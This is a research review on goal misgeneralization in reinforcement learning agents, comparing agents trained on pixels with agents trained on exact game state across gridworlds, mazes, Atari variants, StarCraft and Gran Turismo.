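Monster Gridworld starts with five monsters, five shields and five apples on a 14 by 14 grid. The agent gains 1 point of reward for each apple and loses 1 for each collision with a monster, unless it has a shield, in which case the collision destroys both the monster and the shield. The agent's input is the full grid plus the number of shields it is carrying. Collecting a shield gives no reward, but shields are useful while monsters remain.

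Some agents trained on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In test episodes of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters and then kept collecting shields, which were now useless. They gathered fewer apples than agents trained on 200 steps. Agents trained on 100 steps behaved almost exactly like the 200-step group, because their episodes were long enough to include periods without monsters.

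The empty monster channel gave the agent all the information it needed, but the agent lacked practice in situations where that channel was empty and the shields had lost their value. The failure was also partial, since the short-episode agents still collected some apples. Shah and colleagues place the agents' behaviour on a spectrum between preferring shields only when monsters are present and preferring them always. The form of the input should matter only moderately for this kind of instrumental goal. The result is consistent with that, although the experiment had no image version to compare.

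### Trees cut to extinction

In Tree Gridworld, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each tree it chops on a 10 by 10 grid that holds at most ten trees. New trees appear at random, and more often when more trees are standing. With *n* trees left, the chance of a new one is 0.3 × log(1 + *n*) / log(11), which is about 29% with nine trees and 9% with one. If no trees are left, the chance is one in a million.

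The agent learned continually, with no separate test phase and no resets. At first it was so clumsy that chopping faster always earned it more reward. As it improved, it cut down every tree in most of the 256 copies of its world and then went through a long period with almost no reward. Eventually it learned to chop only when at least seven trees remained. When the researchers set the minimum growth rate to zero, the forest never grew back, so the agent could not learn from the mistake.

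While trees were plentiful, "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible" required nearly the same behaviour. They began to require different behaviour when the agent became skilled enough to make trees scarce. This is weaker evidence of a wrong goal than the mazes provide, because an agent that hadn't yet learned how regrowth works would behave much like one that had settled on chopping fast. The case does show that an exact view of the remaining trees didn't stop the agent from destroying them. Shah and colleagues also caution that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of how common it is.

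### An agent that followed the wrong guide

In another case, an agent followed a bot through coloured spheres in the wrong order. It moved through a three-dimensional world with hills and obstacles, which it sensed with a simulated laser scanner rather than a camera. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), which introduced the agent, describes a scanner with a 14 by 14 grid of rays. Each ray gives the type of the first object it hits, the distance to it and, for spheres only, the colour. Human players in the same world used a camera view of 640 by 480 pixels.

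The encoding is therefore similar to an object list with types already labelled, but the information is incomplete. Obstacles block the rays, and the rays don't detect the boundary of the world. Most importantly, the agent doesn't receive the correct order of the spheres. With five spheres, a random guess at the order succeeds one time in twelve. The expert bot got the order from the simulator, so in training the agent could do well by following the bot.

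Training also rewarded the network for predicting the bot's relative position, using privileged state that the policy never received. Without this objective, the agents learned nothing useful and scored zero. The objective probably also made "follow the bot" unusually easy to learn as a goal, much as extra channels did for the dish, but no experiment has tested that explanation.

The agent followed the bot reliably. Each task had two equally good orders, one the reverse of the other, and in 1,000 trials every complete correct circuit the agent made went in the direction the bot had shown. Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023), in *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, the journal version of the work, report that the agent also copied an incorrect path and kept repeating it after the bot had disappeared. They call this "objective misgeneralisation" and find it unsurprising,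 since the agent had met only near-perfect experts. They propose training with noisy experts and with experts that have different objectives, which would add the missing situations where following the expert and doing the task correctly require different actions.

In this case, unlike in the mazes, more information might have helped. The 2022 paper includes a short proof that an agent gains nothing from watching the bot if it observes everything relevant to its reward and learns a separate value for each state. Such an agent could ignore the bot if its input included the correct order. A neural network might still learn to follow the bot if that were easier than reading the order.

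## Which wrong goals do agents learn from pixels?

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze to test whether it would follow the target's colour or its shape. The line appeared in random places, so the agent could not rely on its position. In 102 test runs with a yellow gem and a red line, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time, not counting runs where it had to cross the red line to get there.

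Nothing in training favoured "line" over "yellow", so an agent that goes to the gem has learned a wrong goal only if the designer wanted it to seek lines. The maze is therefore better evidence of which features agents pick up than of how much harm a wrong goal does.

### The colour channel explanation

In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek reran this experiment and found that the objects were often missing from the images the agent saw. The game draws each level at 512 by 512 pixels and shrinks it to 64 by 64 for the agent. In a sample of 100 levels with the largest mazes, shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. An object that survived was a patch of one to four coloured pixels. The agent often couldn't have chosen the red line because the line wasn't in its input, so the 89% is weak evidence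 of a preference for colour.

They then built a simpler maze of 5 by 5 squares, with no dead ends, pure colours, and shapes that stayed visible after shrinking. A training run took 40 minutes of GPU time instead of 40 hours, so they could train over 1,000 agents and test them in over 10 million episodes. The first 100 agents differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the training levels. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, while an agent moving at random took 96. Agents stepped on the other object by accident about 20% of the time, so choosing an object in 80% of episodes counts as a full preference.

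Most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line. A few had no preference but were just as competent. When the researchers made the line green, many agents chose it, though others still chose the gem. A general preference for colour over shape can't explain this change, because neither line was yellow.

The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose starts from how a computer stores an image, which is as three grids of numbers for red, green and blue. Pure yellow is full red plus full green with no blue. On a black background, the objects look like this in each channel:

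| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training target) | line | line | empty |
| Red line | line | empty | empty |
| Green line | empty | line | empty |
| Yellow gem | gem | gem | empty |

An agent that finds its target through the green channel can't see the red line, so it goes to the gem. In that channel, the green line looks identical to the training target, so the agent chooses it over the gem. The agent follows the same rule in both tests, even though it seems to prefer colour in the first and shape in the second. Shape still plays some part, because the agent has to prefer a line to a gem within the green channel. The channel an agent uses is arbitrary and can change if it is retrained with a different seed.

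The maze in the first experiment had textured backgrounds, whose colours were unevenly spread over the three channels. This may be why the red and green lines gave different results. With black backgrounds, the two results looked much more alike. A new set of 100 agents split roughly evenly between a red line and a green line, and many had no strong preference.

If the channel explanation is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. In a regression across the 100 agents, the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56). Ramanauskas and Şimşek call the relationship reasonably strong but weaker than they expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line but the red line to the yellow gem, so it had probably learned something about shape as well as colour.

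Another result doesn't fit the explanation well. The researchers trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background, where only the red channel shows the target. When tested with a yellow line and a red gem, the agents should have chosen the yellow line, because it looks the same as the target in the red channel. But about half of them went for the gem. The paper doesn't explain why. Perhaps those agents had also learned that the target is dark in the green channel, but that is a guess.

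Abdel Sadek and colleagues found a similar effect in their mazes, where they deliberately used an encoding with extra dish channels. Here the bias came from the standard image format, which nobody had chosen with goals in mind.

### Rare agents

Ramanauskas and Şimşek looked for outliers by training 512 agents to reach a white line, which appears in the red, green and blue channels, and testing each agent on 11 pairs of objects. Only one agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly competent. Another did worse than random movement whenever both objects were pure red, green or blue lines. Two seemed to ignore the blue channel, because they did not prefer the white line to a yellow one.

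If one agent in 512 has an unusual goal, a developer who trains 100 agents has about an 82% chance of never seeing it. The rate is very uncertain because it comes from a single agent. Still, the result means that a finding about one trained agent may not hold for another trained the same way.

### Goals that persist through further training

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026), Brown and Young train agents on one target or on two in a row. The agents see 8 by 8 mazes as 128 by 128 pixel colour images. Each target is a black, red or blue cross, plus, diamond or ring.

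The researchers trained 12 agents on one target each, then trained copies of them on a second target, which gave 108 agents for the main analysis. They also trained agents in mazes that contained a distractor, an object that gave no reward, which brought the total to 298. The tests added one new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs. Each agent played 100 episodes with every pair.

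Agents in the main analysis had never been in a maze with two objects, so their choices could have been erratic. To check, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo system that rates chess players. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the predictions were right for 89.73% of pairs across all 298 agents. Each agent's preferences were coherent in the sense that one ranking explained most of its choices. The agents ignored most objects, though less so after training on more varied targets.

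Shape usually mattered more than colour. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond valued red strongly and the diamond shape only weakly. Black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the least influence of any feature.

Goals from the first stage of training often survived the second, so training an agent on a new goal is not a reliable way to remove an old one. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds. If the two targets shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned less about the second target's new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than one trained only on the red cross.

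### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young's prediction method, called latent policy gradients, replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten hidden numbers, *w*, and simulates how training changes them. Each object is a list of features, *φ*, with a 1 for its colour, a 1 for its shape and 0 elsewhere. Its value to the agent is

*v* = *φ* · *Sw*

where *S* is a table of numbers that sets how quickly the agent learns to value each feature and how much learning one feature affects another. In a maze with a single object, the agent reaches it with probability e^*v* / (1 + e^*v*). The simulation changes *w* in small steps to make reaching the training target more likely, plus a bonus of strength τ for staying somewhat random. Without a distractor, the steps would eventually stop when the target's value reached 1/τ. For a second stage, the simulation carries on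 from the values that the first stage left behind.

The method has 57 adjustable numbers shared by all agents: 55 in *S*, the bonus strength τ, and a starting value for *w*. An agent's own *w* comes only from its list of training targets and distractors, so the method can make predictions for a new training history without testing the agent.

The arithmetic shows why old goals persist. The fitted τ is 0.698, so training stops when the target is worth about 1.43. Starting from zero for simplicity (the fitted starting value is slightly negative), the fitted numbers give these values for each feature:

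| Feature | Trained on a red cross only | Trained on a red diamond, then a red cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.47 | 1.07 |
| Cross | 0.97 | 0.36 |
| Diamond | −0.05 | 0.60 |

In both cases the values of red and cross add up to 1.43. An agent trained first on the red diamond already values red, so a red cross starts at 42% of the value it needs. The second stage only has to make up the difference, so the cross gains less value. That stage hardly changes the value of the diamond, because the agent meets no diamonds in it. This resembles the linear example with the cheese and the dish, where features that were active together shared the credit.

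Brown and Young measure errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect prediction of how often the agent reaches each object or neither. The method has an error of 0.151, compared with 0.368 for treating all three outcomes as equally likely. Fitting a separate value for every object directly to each agent's choices takes 7,152 numbers and still leaves an error of 0.092. On training histories left out of the fitting, the method does nearly as well, with an error of 0.153. When fitted only on agents with one training stage, it predicts two-stage agents with an error of 0.185, about half that of the equal-chances guess.

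In the full fit, the method picked the preferred object in 87.7% of pairs. Excluding episodes in which the agent reached neither object lowered this to 79.0%, which better measures how well the method predicts a choice between two goals. A version that ignored everything before the last stage did clearly worse, with an error of 0.204. A version that ignored only the order of the stages had an error of 0.153, so order accounted for little of the overall variation, although it sometimes had a large effect when two targets shared a feature.

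These results come from one type of network in one simple game, with one seed per agent. Changing the seed changed agents' preferences in the yellow-line maze, so some of the remaining error may be due to chance, which no description of the training could predict.

### Why colour in one maze and shape in another?

Brown and Young attribute the influence of shape to the inductive biases of convolutional networks. But the agents in the yellow-line maze were convolutional too, so this can't be the whole explanation. Those agents used a deeper residual network, while Brown and Young's used a plain one with three convolutional layers, and nobody has trained both networks on the same images.

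The earlier studies that Brown and Young cite don't settle the matter either, because their labels could have taught the networks to use shape. *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks* (Ritter, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) tested networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The networks matched objects by shape rather than colour 68% of the time on one set of pictures and 97% on another, but the preference varied greatly with the random seed. *Learning Inductive Biases with Simple Neural Networks* (Feinman and Lake, 2018) found a shape bias in small networks trained to name objects by shape.

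Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, tested this possibility with a convolutional agent trained on pixels by reinforcement learning. The agent saw a word and had to bump into the matching object in a three-dimensional room. Some made-up words always went with one colour and one shape during training. The researchers then tested whether the agent would follow colour or shape when objects matched only one of the two. After learning eight colour words and eight shape words, it followed colour. It developed a notable shape bias only after training on 20 shape words and no colour words. Hill and colleagues conclude that the training data probably matter more than the convolutional design, and suggest that colour has an advantage because pixel values encode it directly.

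This makes Brown and Young's result more surprising, since each of their training stages had a single target and so rewarded colour and shape equally. Resolution may be part of the reason. In the original yellow-line maze, the target was only one to four pixels, so it had hardly any shape to learn. But colour channels still had a large effect in the simplified maze, which used about 13 pixels per square, close to Brown and Young's 16.

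The background is another possible cause, though this is conjecture. Against black, a red cross and a blue cross show up in different colour channels. Against white, both appear in the green channel as the same dark cross, so an agent using that channel would treat them as the same object and seem to prefer shape. Brown and Young's mazes have black walls and a floor that isn't black, so something like this could have happened there. It would also fit the results in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021), where Scimeca, Oh and colleagues trained three kinds of image classifier on simple coloured shapes against black. When colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, all three relied mainly on colour. Scimeca and colleagues explain this differently, arguing that colour is the simplest cue to describe.

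The particular shapes also matter. Brown and Young's fitted feature strengths are 8.9 for the cross, about 6.1 for the plus and the ring, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for the diamond. A study that used only diamonds might have concluded that colour outweighs shape. Training both types of network on the same objects drawn on black, grey and white floors would test most of these explanations at once. For now, it isn't safe to assume that agents trained on pixels generally prefer either colour or shape.

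### When new visuals break competence

In the yellow-line maze, changing an object's colour usually sent agents to a different target without making them worse at navigating. Other visual changes cause capability failures instead. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) measures the effects of such changes in a side-scrolling platform game where only the rendering differs between training and testing. The agent earns reward for moving further right than before and is penalised for jumping, standing still and using up time. An episode counts as a success if the agent covers 490 units; a near-perfect run covers about 500.

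The benchmark has 34 pairs of training and test visuals, each of which changes one thing. Cherepanov and colleagues trained ten agents per pair with a standard convolutional network. The averages for each kind of change were:

| What changed | Success with training visuals | Success with new visuals | Drop in distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image filters, such as brightness or hue | 0.83 | 0.11 | 12% |
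| Lighting effects | 0.82 | 0.16 | 21% |
| Colour of the ground | 0.86 | 0.32 | 4% |
| Background | 0.90 | 0.42 | 30% |
| Added distracting figures | 0.81 | 0.56 | 4% |
| Look of the agent's character | 0.76 | 0.60 | 2% |

With a new filter or new lighting, the agents still covered most of the distance but rarely finished. The lower success rates are better evidence of a capability failure than of a wrong goal. The behavior looks a little like that in CoinRun, where agents kept running right and ignored the coin, but in this game moving right earns the reward and there is no other target to pursue. Moving right also takes little skill. A fixed policy that always presses "right" and "jump" succeeds in 59% of episodes, although penalties bring its return below that of random play. The table may also understate the drop in performance, because each figure uses the best value a run reached at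 any point in training, and a run's best distance and best success rate could come from different moments.

Cherepanov and colleagues prove a simple result that covers both kinds of failure. If a renderer ξ turns state *s* into image *o* with probability *O*_ξ(*o* | *s*), then a policy π that acts on single images behaves exactly like this policy acting on states:

π_ξ(*a* | *s*) = Σₒ π(*a* | *o*) *O*_ξ(*o* | *s*)

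Changing the visuals is thus equivalent to replacing one state-based policy with another in an unchanged game. The formula doesn't determine whether the new policy is incompetent or competently pursues something else. In the yellow-line maze, the test levels contained a second object that matched what the agent had learned to look for, so an agent could change targets and still navigate well. Some agents still became less competent when the line was blue.

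The two kinds of failure also need different remedies. In KAGE-Bench, agents trained on a black background fell from 0.90 to 0.01 when the background became purple, lime or indigo. Agents trained on red, green and blue backgrounds fell only from 0.80 to 0.65 on the same new colours. After training with three background pictures, agents did as well with a new picture as with the old ones. But an agent wouldn't learn from varied backgrounds whether its target is "yellow" or "line". It would need levels that separate the two, with lines of other colours or yellow objects that earn nothing.

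An agent that received only the exact positions and velocities in KAGE-Bench would be unaffected by all 34 changes, because none of them would alter its input. In the yellow-line maze, an input that listed colour and shape would not protect the agent in this way.

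## Which input generalizes better when both are tried on the same game?

Which input generalizes better depends on what changes in the game. New colours hardly affect an agent that receives a list of objects, but they often cause an agent that receives the screen image to fail. When the rules or the layout change, both agents usually fail. How the list encodes positions can matter more than whether the agent receives a list or an image.

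Most of the direct evidence comes from Atari games. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025) tested trained agents on HackAtari, their collection of altered versions of the games the agents had learned. Most of the changes make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same, so added difficulty is unlikely to explain an agent's failure.

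### Changing a game by editing its memory

The researchers change the games by overwriting parts of the console's working memory during play, because the original programs are proprietary and they couldn't rewrite the rules. In Pong, for example, they found the byte that holds the ball's horizontal speed. Whenever its value indicates that the ball is moving towards the agent, their software resets the opponent's vertical position to its previous value, so the opponent stands still until the ball turns back.

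Other edits turn the agent's boxer red in Boxing or stop the traffic in Freeway, where a chicken crosses a road. Others remove the monkeys and coconuts from Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to reach her joey. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) note in *JAXtari* that this method can change only what is stored in the game's memory, so most edits switch something off. For example, it can't move the ladders in Kangaroo, because their positions aren't in memory.

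HackAtari includes at least 224 changes to more than 33 games, but the experiments used far fewer. The paper gives both 30 and 32 as the number in its main test, and the appendix lists 32, across 17 games. A smaller comparison with human players used one change in each of 15 games.

### The agents and the human players

The agents trained only on the original games and could not learn during the tests. Some received ordinary pixels. Others received masked images, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025) introduced. To make these images, a detector finds the objects on the screen and software blanks out the background. A "binary mask" shows every object as a plain patch with no colour. A version called "planes" gives each type of object its own channel.

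The remaining agents started from a list of objects. One kind passed the type, position and bounding box of each object in two successive frames to a neural network. *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes the other kind, SCoBots, which first turn the objects' properties into relations that a person can understand, such as the distance between two objects. A decision tree then picks the action through a series of yes-or-no tests.

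All the object-based agents learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, so the closest comparison is a PPO agent that received pixels. The match is inexact because the mask agents trained on 40 million frames and the pixel agent on 200 million. The paper also describes the pixel agent's network inconsistently, as a small standard one in the main text and a more elaborate type in an appendix. IMPALA, another pixel agent, used a different algorithm and a more complex network.

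The number of human players varies within the paper too. According to the appendix, 160 people completed the study and 128 remained after exclusions, but the main text gives both 128 and 134. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original version for 15 minutes and the altered version for another 15. Average scores rose on the altered version in 13 of the 15 games, including Kangaroo, where they went from 460 to 2,431. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the altered version adds police cars, and by more in Ms. Pac-Man, where it replaces the maze.

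These results show that people could play the altered games, but exaggerate the contrast with the agents. People always played the altered version last, after at least 25 minutes of practice, and had 15 minutes to adjust to it, while the agents had no time to adjust.

### How much each agent lost

An altered game may be easier or harder to score in by accident, so Delfosse and colleagues measure each agent's lead over random play. If *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the agent's scores in the original and altered games, and *R*₁ and *R*₂ are the scores of a random player, the change in performance is

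((*M*₂ − *R*₂) − (*M*₁ − *R*₁)) / |*M*₁ − *R*₁|

A value of −100% means the agent does no better than random play. In Pong, a random player scores −20.62 with or without the lazy opponent. The pixel PPO agent fell from 18 to −15, so its lead over random play shrank from 38.62 to 5.62, a change of −85%.

The table shows the number of games, out of 15, in which each agent lost less than 30%. Delfosse and colleagues report the tree agent's count, and the other counts are calculated from their raw scores.

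| Agent | Input | Games with a loss under 30% |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | Pixels | 1 |
| IMPALA | Pixels | 5 |
| PPO | Binary masks | 7 |
| PPO | Planes | 6 |
| PPO with a network | Object list | 6 |
| SCoBots (decision tree) | Object list and relations | 9 |

By this measure, every object-based agent did better than the matching pixel agent. But some of them scored so low in the original games that their scores couldn't fall much. The tree agent scored 0 in the original Kangaroo and 21 in the original Breakout, where the pixel agent scored 391. The pixel agent scored higher than the tree agent in 14 of the 15 original games.

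The advantage looks much smaller in the final scores. In the altered games, the tree agent beat the pixel PPO agent in seven, lost in six, and tied at zero in two. The agent that fed its object list to a network did worse, with five wins, eight losses and two ties. Agents given object lists therefore lost a smaller proportion of their skill, but didn't reliably outscore the pixel agent.

IMPALA's average score over the full set of altered games stayed above 1, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is a professional human tester, but it lost more than half its lead over random play in 10 of the 15 games in the smaller comparison. The professional scores come from the original games, so a score above 1 on an easier version doesn't mean the agent would beat a person on that version. In River Raid, where players fly a jet along a river, one change allows shooting only at unavoidable obstacles.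 Ordinary people averaged 13,223 on this version, and IMPALA scored 1,656.

### New colours and new rules

When the agent's boxer turned red, the pixel PPO agent's score fell from 99 points to −1. The binary-mask agent stayed at 96, the object-list network at 87 and the tree agent at 51. The inputs to these three agents don't include colour, so the change didn't alter them.

Another type of mask, which blanks out the background but keeps the objects' colours, helps confirm this explanation. In Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Turning the paddle and ball red cut the score of agents with these coloured masks from 216 to 99, while the score of agents with binary masks fell only from 259 to 256. Binary masks protect agents by leaving out colour, which would be a handicap in a game where colour matters.

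Changes to the rules or layout were much harder for all the agents. In Frostbite, the player builds an igloo by jumping between drifting ice floes. When the floes stood still in a line, the object-list network's score fell from 2,821 to 60 and the tree agent's from 1,931 to 70, while people's scores rose from 1,373 to 7,540. In the new Ms. Pac-Man maze, both object-list agents scored no better than random play, while people lost only about 37% of their lead over random play.

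### What the decision tree adds

The tree agent maintained its performance in Pong, Freeway and River Raid, where the object-list network's performance collapsed. Against the lazy opponent in Pong, the network's score fell from 19 to −20, almost the worst possible, while the tree agent's rose from 16 to 17. With the traffic stopped in Freeway, the network fell from 31 crossings to none, while the tree agent improved from 30 to 41.

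Both agents started from object lists, so the list alone can't explain the tree agent's success in these games. Unlike the other agent, the tree agent also used relations that people had chosen and had a decision tree as its policy. Delfosse and colleagues' comparison changes both together. Training a network on the relations and a tree on the plain list would show how much each contributes.

The relations seem the more likely cause, though this is a guess. A decision tree can overfit to its training games just as a network can, while a rule such as "move up if the ball is above the paddle" still works when the opponent freezes. But using symbols isn't enough to produce such a rule, since earlier symbolic agents also learned to rely on the opponent's position in Pong.

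### Positions relative to the player

A later test in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* shows how much the encoding of an object list matters. It compared pixels with two kinds of list, one giving absolute coordinates and the other giving coordinates relative to the player. The relative list only requires subtracting the player's position from each object's. It omits the player's own position, but an agent can usually infer that from objects that never move.

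The researchers trained PPO agents on 13 Atari games and tested them without further training on ten HackAtari changes, one per game. The last column gives the results of their shift test, which trims the empty border and so moves the whole picture slightly.

| Input | Network | Loss on HackAtari changes | Loss on a shifted picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels | Convolutional | 7% | 88% |
| Absolute list | Fully connected | 62% | 44% |
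| Absolute list | Transformer | 30% | 50% |
| Relative list | Fully connected | 7% | 5% |
| Relative list | Transformer | 4% | About 1% |

On the HackAtari changes, agents trained on pixels did far better than those trained on absolute object lists, the reverse of the earlier comparison. The choice of changes probably explains much of this, since none of the ten simply recolours the game, the kind of change where object lists have their clearest advantage. The loss is also measured relative to the lowest possible score instead of random play.

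Delfosse and colleagues' raw scores show hints of the same pattern in some of the changes they left out of the 15-game comparison. When the two boxers swapped positions, their pixel PPO agent's score fell from 99 to 57, while the object-list network's fell from 87 to −35. In Amidar, a maze game, changing the enemies' type raised the pixel agent's score from 1,052 to 1,313 but lowered the object-list network's from 357 to 25. The later test includes both changes.

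Relative positions helped because they were measured from an object that was important to the decision, not just because they stay the same when the whole picture shifts. In Tag, a game where a player chases a target among distractors, transformer agents made 22.4 catches per episode with positions relative to the player, 1.8 with absolute positions and 1.4 with positions relative to a fixed landmark. Positions relative to the landmark also stay the same when the picture shifts, but they differ from absolute positions only by a constant.

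Even shuffling the order of the objects in the list reduced the fully connected agents' performance by 85% to 93%, whether the positions were absolute or relative. The transformers were unaffected because their design doesn't depend on order. All of these lists describe the same scene, so testing only one of them can't establish how state compares with pixels.

### Wrong goals or lost skill?

Delfosse and colleagues call agents that rely on shortcuts misaligned, a broader label than goal misgeneralization. A low score alone can't distinguish goal misgeneralization from a loss of skill, because a CoinRun agent that runs skilfully past the coin may score no higher than one that stands still. Telling the two apart also requires evidence of how the agent behaves.

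The failures after colour changes look like capability failures, as in KAGE-Bench. The pixel agent whose boxer turned red did about as well as a random player, and nothing suggests that it was skilfully pursuing another goal. The drop in Pong also looks like a capability failure. The agents had used the opponent's position to predict where the ball would go, and they missed the ball when that position no longer predicted it.

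Kangaroo is the best candidate for a game in which agents learned the wrong goal. The player earns points for punching monkeys as well as for reaching the joey, and Delfosse and colleagues report that agents put killing enemies ahead of rescuing the joey. With the monkeys removed, the pixel PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0, even though the route to the joey was now safe.

This still isn't a clear case of goal misgeneralization. The punches earned reward in training, so an agent that favored them was doing what the reward encouraged. If the designers wanted a rescue, they misspecified the reward. With no monkeys left, a score of 0 could mean that the agent still had the goal of fighting them or that it couldn't play effectively without them. The same ambiguity applies in the submarine game Seaquest, where every PPO agent scored 0 once the enemies were gone, while people averaged 12,192.

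A better test would keep the monkeys but put them and the joey in different directions, so the agent could show its skill whichever it chose. JAXtari makes such tests easier because it rewrites the Atari games in code that researchers can edit, for example to move ladders or change rewards. It offers each game as pixels or as a list of the objects on screen that omits hidden facts such as respawn timers. The networks for the two inputs have about the same number of parameters. In its first experiments, PPO agents again performed worse on most of the altered games, and new artwork alone made pixel agents fail in several.

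In the JAXtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues warn that not every change to a game is a fair test of generalization, since some alter the objective or the best policy. They recommend reporting results for visual changes separately from results for changes to dynamics or rewards.

### When a first-person view helped

Agents given the simplest and most complete view of a game don't always generalize best. *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent* (Hill, Lampinen and colleagues, 2019) compared a grid world seen from above with a three-dimensional room seen in first person. In both worlds, agents learned to lift ten objects and to put three of them on a bed. The test was to put the other seven on the bed, a new combination of a familiar action and familiar objects.

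| View | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Whole grid from above | 0.99 | 0.40 |
| Smaller view of the grid, centred on the agent | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| First-person view of the 3D room | 0.99 | 0.63 |

Each condition had only five agents, but the differences between the fixed overhead view and the other two were statistically significant. In an easier task, agents had to find objects with new combinations of colour and shape. They scored 0.97 in 3D and 0.91 in the grid, a difference that could be due to chance.

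Most of the benefit in the putting task seems to come from keeping the agent in the same place in its own view, much as relative coordinates do. The researchers also checked whether agents in the grid struggled because the object they carried hid them from view. Making the agent visible behind the object didn't help, with test accuracy at 0.38 compared with 0.42 when the agent was hidden.

Variety of views may matter too. On the colour and shape task, an agent that moved around the room reached a test accuracy of 1.00, while a classifier that received one still image per instruction reached 0.80. The two used nearly the same network, but the classifier learned from labelled examples and the agent from rewards, and the classifier saw the objects only from a distance, so variety isn't the only possible explanation.

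This result shows that agents can generalize worse from a tidy view of the whole world than from a partial view that moves with them. It isn't evidence that pixels generalize better than exact state, because the grid was also an image, of 99 by 99 pixels. Some agents failed by putting the wrong object on the bed, and others ran out of time without acting decisively.

The same study contains a clearer example of agents going to the wrong target. Agents learned instructions such as "find a box" and "find something that is not a box" in a room with two objects. After learning the negative form with six words, they followed it correctly for new words 40% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance, so they more often went to the object they had been told to avoid. With 100 training words, accuracy rose to 78%.

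A later test suggests that generalization depends on the network as well as the number of words. *Systematic Generalisation through Task Temporal Logic and Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) tested negation again in two-dimensional maps, with no more than six training instructions. Some convolutional networks generalized, while others hardly did. The successful ones had a structure aligned with the map, meaning roughly that their filters fit its squares. A standard network could be aligned with one game but not another, so changing how a game is drawn might change which network generalizes.

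### Game state and camera views at the highest level of play

Large game-playing systems show that restricting an agent's view need not reduce its skill much. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) plays StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players command armies across a map much larger than the screen. It beat two professional players 5–0 each while receiving a list of every visible unit on the map, whereas human players have to move a camera to see distant units.

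DeepMind then trained two new agents, one with the full-map interface and one that had to move a camera and could observe only what was on screen. Both passed 7,000 on an internal rating scale, above the two professionals, and the camera agent was almost as strong as the other. One of the professionals, Grzegorz Komincz, beat a prototype of the camera agent that had trained for seven days. The final version of AlphaStar, which DeepMind (2019) announced that October, also used a camera view and reached the game's top league. The two new agents differed mainly in how much of the map they could observe at once, so comparing them doesn't test unit lists against raw pixels.

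The Gran Turismo racing games come closer to that test. In *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Imamura, Seno and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on screen images, and it ranked in the top 10% of about 28,000 human players in a time trial. An agent given exact measurements from the game was already outperforming people. Wurman and colleagues later built an agent that beat the best human drivers, and it too used data that a car's own sensors couldn't supply.

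Camera-based agents have since matched the best human drivers. The agent in *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (Vasco, Seno and colleagues, 2024) used only a camera view from the car and on-board readings such as velocity, and it beat the best human drivers in time trials, with one car on the track. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (Lee, Seno and colleagues, 2025) extended this to races against opponents, with an agent whose memory helps it keep track of the course and of cars that have left its view.

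These wins and fast laps show that an agent can do what it is rewarded for in games like those it trained on, but they don't show what it would pursue if a proxy and the intended goal required different actions. The camera agents of 2024 and 2025 both used exact game data during training, not just camera images and on-board readings.

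## What does a pixel-based agent lose or inherit when its teacher saw the state?

An agent that acts on images can fail to learn behaviour its teacher never needed, such as looking around before choosing a direction. It may also inherit its teacher's goal, even if that goal is wrong, although the evidence for this is indirect.

Privileged state can enter the training of a pixel-based agent in three ways. A teacher that receives the state can supply actions for the agent to copy. A critic that receives the state can estimate how much reward the agent's actions will bring, as in the training of the camera-based Gran Turismo agent of Vasco and colleagues. Or the agent's network can learn to predict the state from its observations. In each case, the finished agent uses only its own sensors.

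### Copying a teacher

Teacher-student distillation begins with reinforcement learning on privileged state, which produces the teacher. This is relatively quick because the simulator doesn't have to draw images. The student then learns to choose the same actions from its own observations. If the teacher takes action *a* in state *s* with probability π_T(*a* | *s*), and the student takes it with probability π_S(*a* | *o*) after observation *o*, training minimizes the cross-entropy

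−E[ Σₐ π_T(*a* | *s*) log π_S(*a* | *o*) ]

The loss is lowest when the student's action probabilities match the teacher's as closely as the student's observations allow. It includes no reward, so the student learns about the task only through the teacher's actions.

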